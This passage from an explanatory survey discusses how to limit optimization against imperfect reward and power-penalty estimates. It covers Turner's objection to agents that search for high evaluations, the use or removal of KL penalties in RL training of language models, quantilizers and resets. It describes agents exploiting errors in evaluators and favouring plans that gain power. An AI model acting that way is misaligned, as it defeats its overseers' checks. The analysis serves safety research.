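Approval can also bring back the pressure that the short horizon removed. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) gives the example of an agent that designs scientific experiments. An overseer who rewards statistically significant results encourages false discoveries, while one who checks only whether the agent followed its registered plan may prevent it from discovering anything. If a learned model supplies the approval, the agent is again optimizing against an estimate.

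Shah and colleagues point out that nobody has tested most of these methods in frontier systems, with the notable exception of myopic training with approval. For routine work, a uniform limit seems worthwhile because it sacrifices little usefulness and a serious gain in power might be impossible to reverse. For work far beyond the base policy, even sacrificing a lot of usefulness adds little safety, and designers would do better to improve the penalty estimate or restrict what the agent can access.

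### Should an agent search for high scores at all?

Alexander Turner, who helped develop AUP, objects to a more basic part of this setup. In the LessWrong post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Turner argues that designers shouldn't build agents whose goal is to get a high evaluation for their plans. Such an agent has a reason to look for mistakes in the evaluation, and in a large enough space of plans it will find some. Turner thinks that making the evaluator robust against every plan the agent could think of is a needlessly hard problem.

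Turner proposes instead an agent that values the thing being estimated, not the estimate. An agent that wants diamonds estimates how many a plan will produce and wants that estimate to be accurate, whereas an agent that wants a high estimate would accept a plan that made the estimate wrongly high. By this standard, an agent that maximizes R − λP̂ has the wrong goal. An agent averse to gaining power would recheck its estimate if a drastic plan scored surprisingly low on power gain.

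One commenter on the post said that refusing to build systems that search for high-scoring plans might be fine if planning turned out not to be useful, or if one could convince everyone else to refuse too. They added that otherwise, someone has to work out how to get the benefits of planning safely. Another argued that an agent that didn't search for the best plan would lose to an equally capable one that did. Turner replied that searching every plan is wasteful, because the agent must then spend effort protecting its evaluations from its own search.

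A more serious objection in the same discussion was that people fall for scams and join cults, even though they usually consider only a few plans and have no wish to deceive themselves. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across at least as many dangerous ideas as that society does. Turner agreed that people sometimes make such mistakes, and came to think that dangerous ideas were more common than first assumed. Turner still maintained that an agent that occasionally stumbles on an error is much safer than one that looks for errors.

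Despite that difference, the optimizer's curse still applies, because it doesn't depend on motive. Turner describes considering at most three plans in most planning sessions. With independent Gaussian errors, the lowest of three penalty estimates is about 0.85σ too low on average, compared with 3.2σ for the lowest of a thousand. So some of the safety of Turner's agent comes from considering few plans, which is itself a limit on optimization.

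When a commenter asked how to give an agent the right values, Turner referred to a separate proposal for training an agent to value diamonds. Designers who wanted an agent to be averse to power would need a training signal for power, which they would probably have to estimate. Turner's objection is therefore a good reason not to make P̂ the agent's goal, but it doesn't remove the need for accurate estimates during training.

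### Do developers still use a KL penalty?

Developers of language models have made only one of the four limits, the KL penalty, a standard part of training, and many have recently dropped it. Most published recipes for reasoning models use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that RLHF normally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, whereas GRPO adds it to the training loss.

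The most common reason for removing the penalty on divergence from a reference model is that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting point. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which kept the penalty, observed that a policy can diverge significantly from its initial reference over thousands of training steps. *DAPO* (2025) dropped the penalty, arguing that it was unnecessary for models that learn to write long chains of reasoning. *Magistral* (2025) reported that the policy diverged substantially even with the penalty, and that keeping a second copy of the model to compute it wasn't worth the resources. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) dropped it because the two copies didn't fit in the memory of two GPUs.

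Other developers, like designers whose plan A is rare, want behavior that the base policy rarely produces. *Learning When to Think* (2026) aimed for a model that sometimes answers at once or stops reasoning early. It set the KL coefficient to zero because a penalty would have discouraged that behavior.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes leaving out the KL penalty as common practice and reports that doing so caused neither overoptimization nor unstable training. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes five training runs, for tasks such as software engineering and tool use, and none used a KL penalty. Several used narrower penalties instead. In one run, a failed answer lost up to 0.25 of its reward for running past about 33,000 tokens.

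Dropping the penalty has also had drawbacks. In *APO* (2025), a study of models that reason about images, training without a KL penalty gave better reasoning scores at most steps, but the gains later eroded. The model trained with the penalty learned more slowly but did consistently better on general benchmarks. *APO* attributes the decline to the model forgetting what it had known. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that without any KL term, a policy ends up using only the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. The paper's own results assume a tiny but positive KL coefficient.

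Most of the recipes without a KL penalty use rewards based on something a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. *DAPO* adopted such a reward explicitly because learned reward models can be exploited. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also sets the KL coefficient to zero, citing earlier findings that the penalty can do harm when the reward is exact. This reasoning doesn't apply to a power penalty, because no program can check how much power a plan gains.

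Evidence from learned rewards is more relevant, and there the penalty can still help. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a KL penalty was effective against early collapse when training on a learned reward. With a stronger reward model of 72 billion parameters, training was already stable, and leaving out the penalty and two other stabilizing techniques gave comparable, and sometimes slightly better, results. The better reward model reduced the need for a limit, at least as measured by benchmark scores.

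*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) kept the penalty but varied its strength by subject. A weak penalty, or none, could work better in mathematics. Training also used a learned reward on general tasks, so a single coefficient would probably have been too strict for some tasks or too loose for others.

They also corrected an error in how GRPO estimates the KL divergence from sampled tokens. The usual formula gives extreme weight to tokens that the current policy has made much less likely than the base policy did, and this noise can destabilize training. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared several ways of computing the penalty by training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. With the penalty coefficient β set to 0.1, the versions with unbiased gradients always did better than the common biased one. Two developers who report the same β may therefore be applying different limits.

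Some recipes have a KL term that doesn't hold the agent near a trusted policy. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO comparison runs penalize the model for moving away from the recent version of itself that generated the training data. Without this penalty, error rose during training when the only reward came at the end. But a policy that stays near its recent versions can still move any distance over many updates. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), developers train separate expert models by reinforcement learning, then train one model to imitate them by minimizing a KL divergence. This keeps the final model close to the optimized experts, so it would also copy any exploits they had learned.

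None of these developers was penalizing power. They judged KL penalties by benchmark scores, stability and compute use, and a rare gain in power might not affect any of these.

### Can designers combine limits?

Combining limits helps most when they fail under different conditions. A cap on λ works only inside its window, and a quantilizer limits the damage if the designers miss the window. The table gives expected R − 2P in the original four-plan example.

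| λ | Maximizer | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Quantilizer, q = 0.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (too low) | −10 | 1.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 (in the window) | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 2 (too high) | −15 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

At q = 0.38, the quantilizer loses half a point if λ is right and saves at least 13 points if it is wrong. A well-chosen λ makes a low q less dangerous, since at λ = 0.7 the top tenth of plans contains only A. Combining the two limits fails when A is as rare as C, because q must then be about 0.01 to pick A reliably, and at that q the agent picks C every time if λ is too high.

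*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues for combining a limit on how far the policy moves with changes to the reward itself, because limiting optimization doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and even a reshaped reward fails under unlimited optimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* adds that different limits control different quantities, such as behavioral drift, the number of updates or the number of candidates, and that each limit's guarantee covers only the quantity it controls. A limit on updates, for example, doesn't guarantee a small change in behavior. The paper also notes that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than regularization. For example, an agent without credentials for a company's bank account can't move its money, regardless of what the penalty model estimates.

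Tests of combinations have had mixed results, and all of them used learned rewards or checkable answers. One risk is that two cautious measures exclude the same good behavior. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* found that a KL penalty made results worse with its cautious reward model, and attributes this to the penalty ruling out good policies far from the base policy. *iADD* (2026) reports a similar drawback for image generators. A KL penalty made training more robust against exploitation, but the results fell short of those from the paper's own method, which balances reward and variety without a KL penalty.

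A series of limited optimization steps can also add up to almost unlimited optimization. Some developers periodically replace the base policy with the current policy and continue training with the same KL penalty. Each round multiplies a plan's odds by another factor of exp(f/β), so k rounds have the same optimum as a single round with a coefficient of β/k. In the four-plan example, four rounds at β = 1 raise the chance of C from 7 percent to 60 percent.

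In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), training with resets reached roughly the same learned reward as training with weaker penalties and no resets, as the formula predicts, but the true reward was significantly higher with resets. The paper concludes that the optimum can't explain the difference, so the path training takes must matter. Resets might therefore be useful in practice, but they weaken any guarantee that compares the agent with the original base policy.

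Designers can also apply a limit selectively, which addresses DeepMind's complaint about uniform restrictions. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) removes the KL penalty on difficult prompts, so that the model can explore, and keeps a divergence term, KL(base‖agent), on a second set of prompts. This term mainly penalizes the agent for abandoning what the base policy does. The aim was to preserve variety in the model's answers, and the design is sensible when a program can check those answers. With a learned power penalty, the same choice would be risky. The base policy seldom succeeds on difficult tasks, so exploits are most likely to outnumber good plans there, and nothing would limit how strongly the agent favored the exploits.
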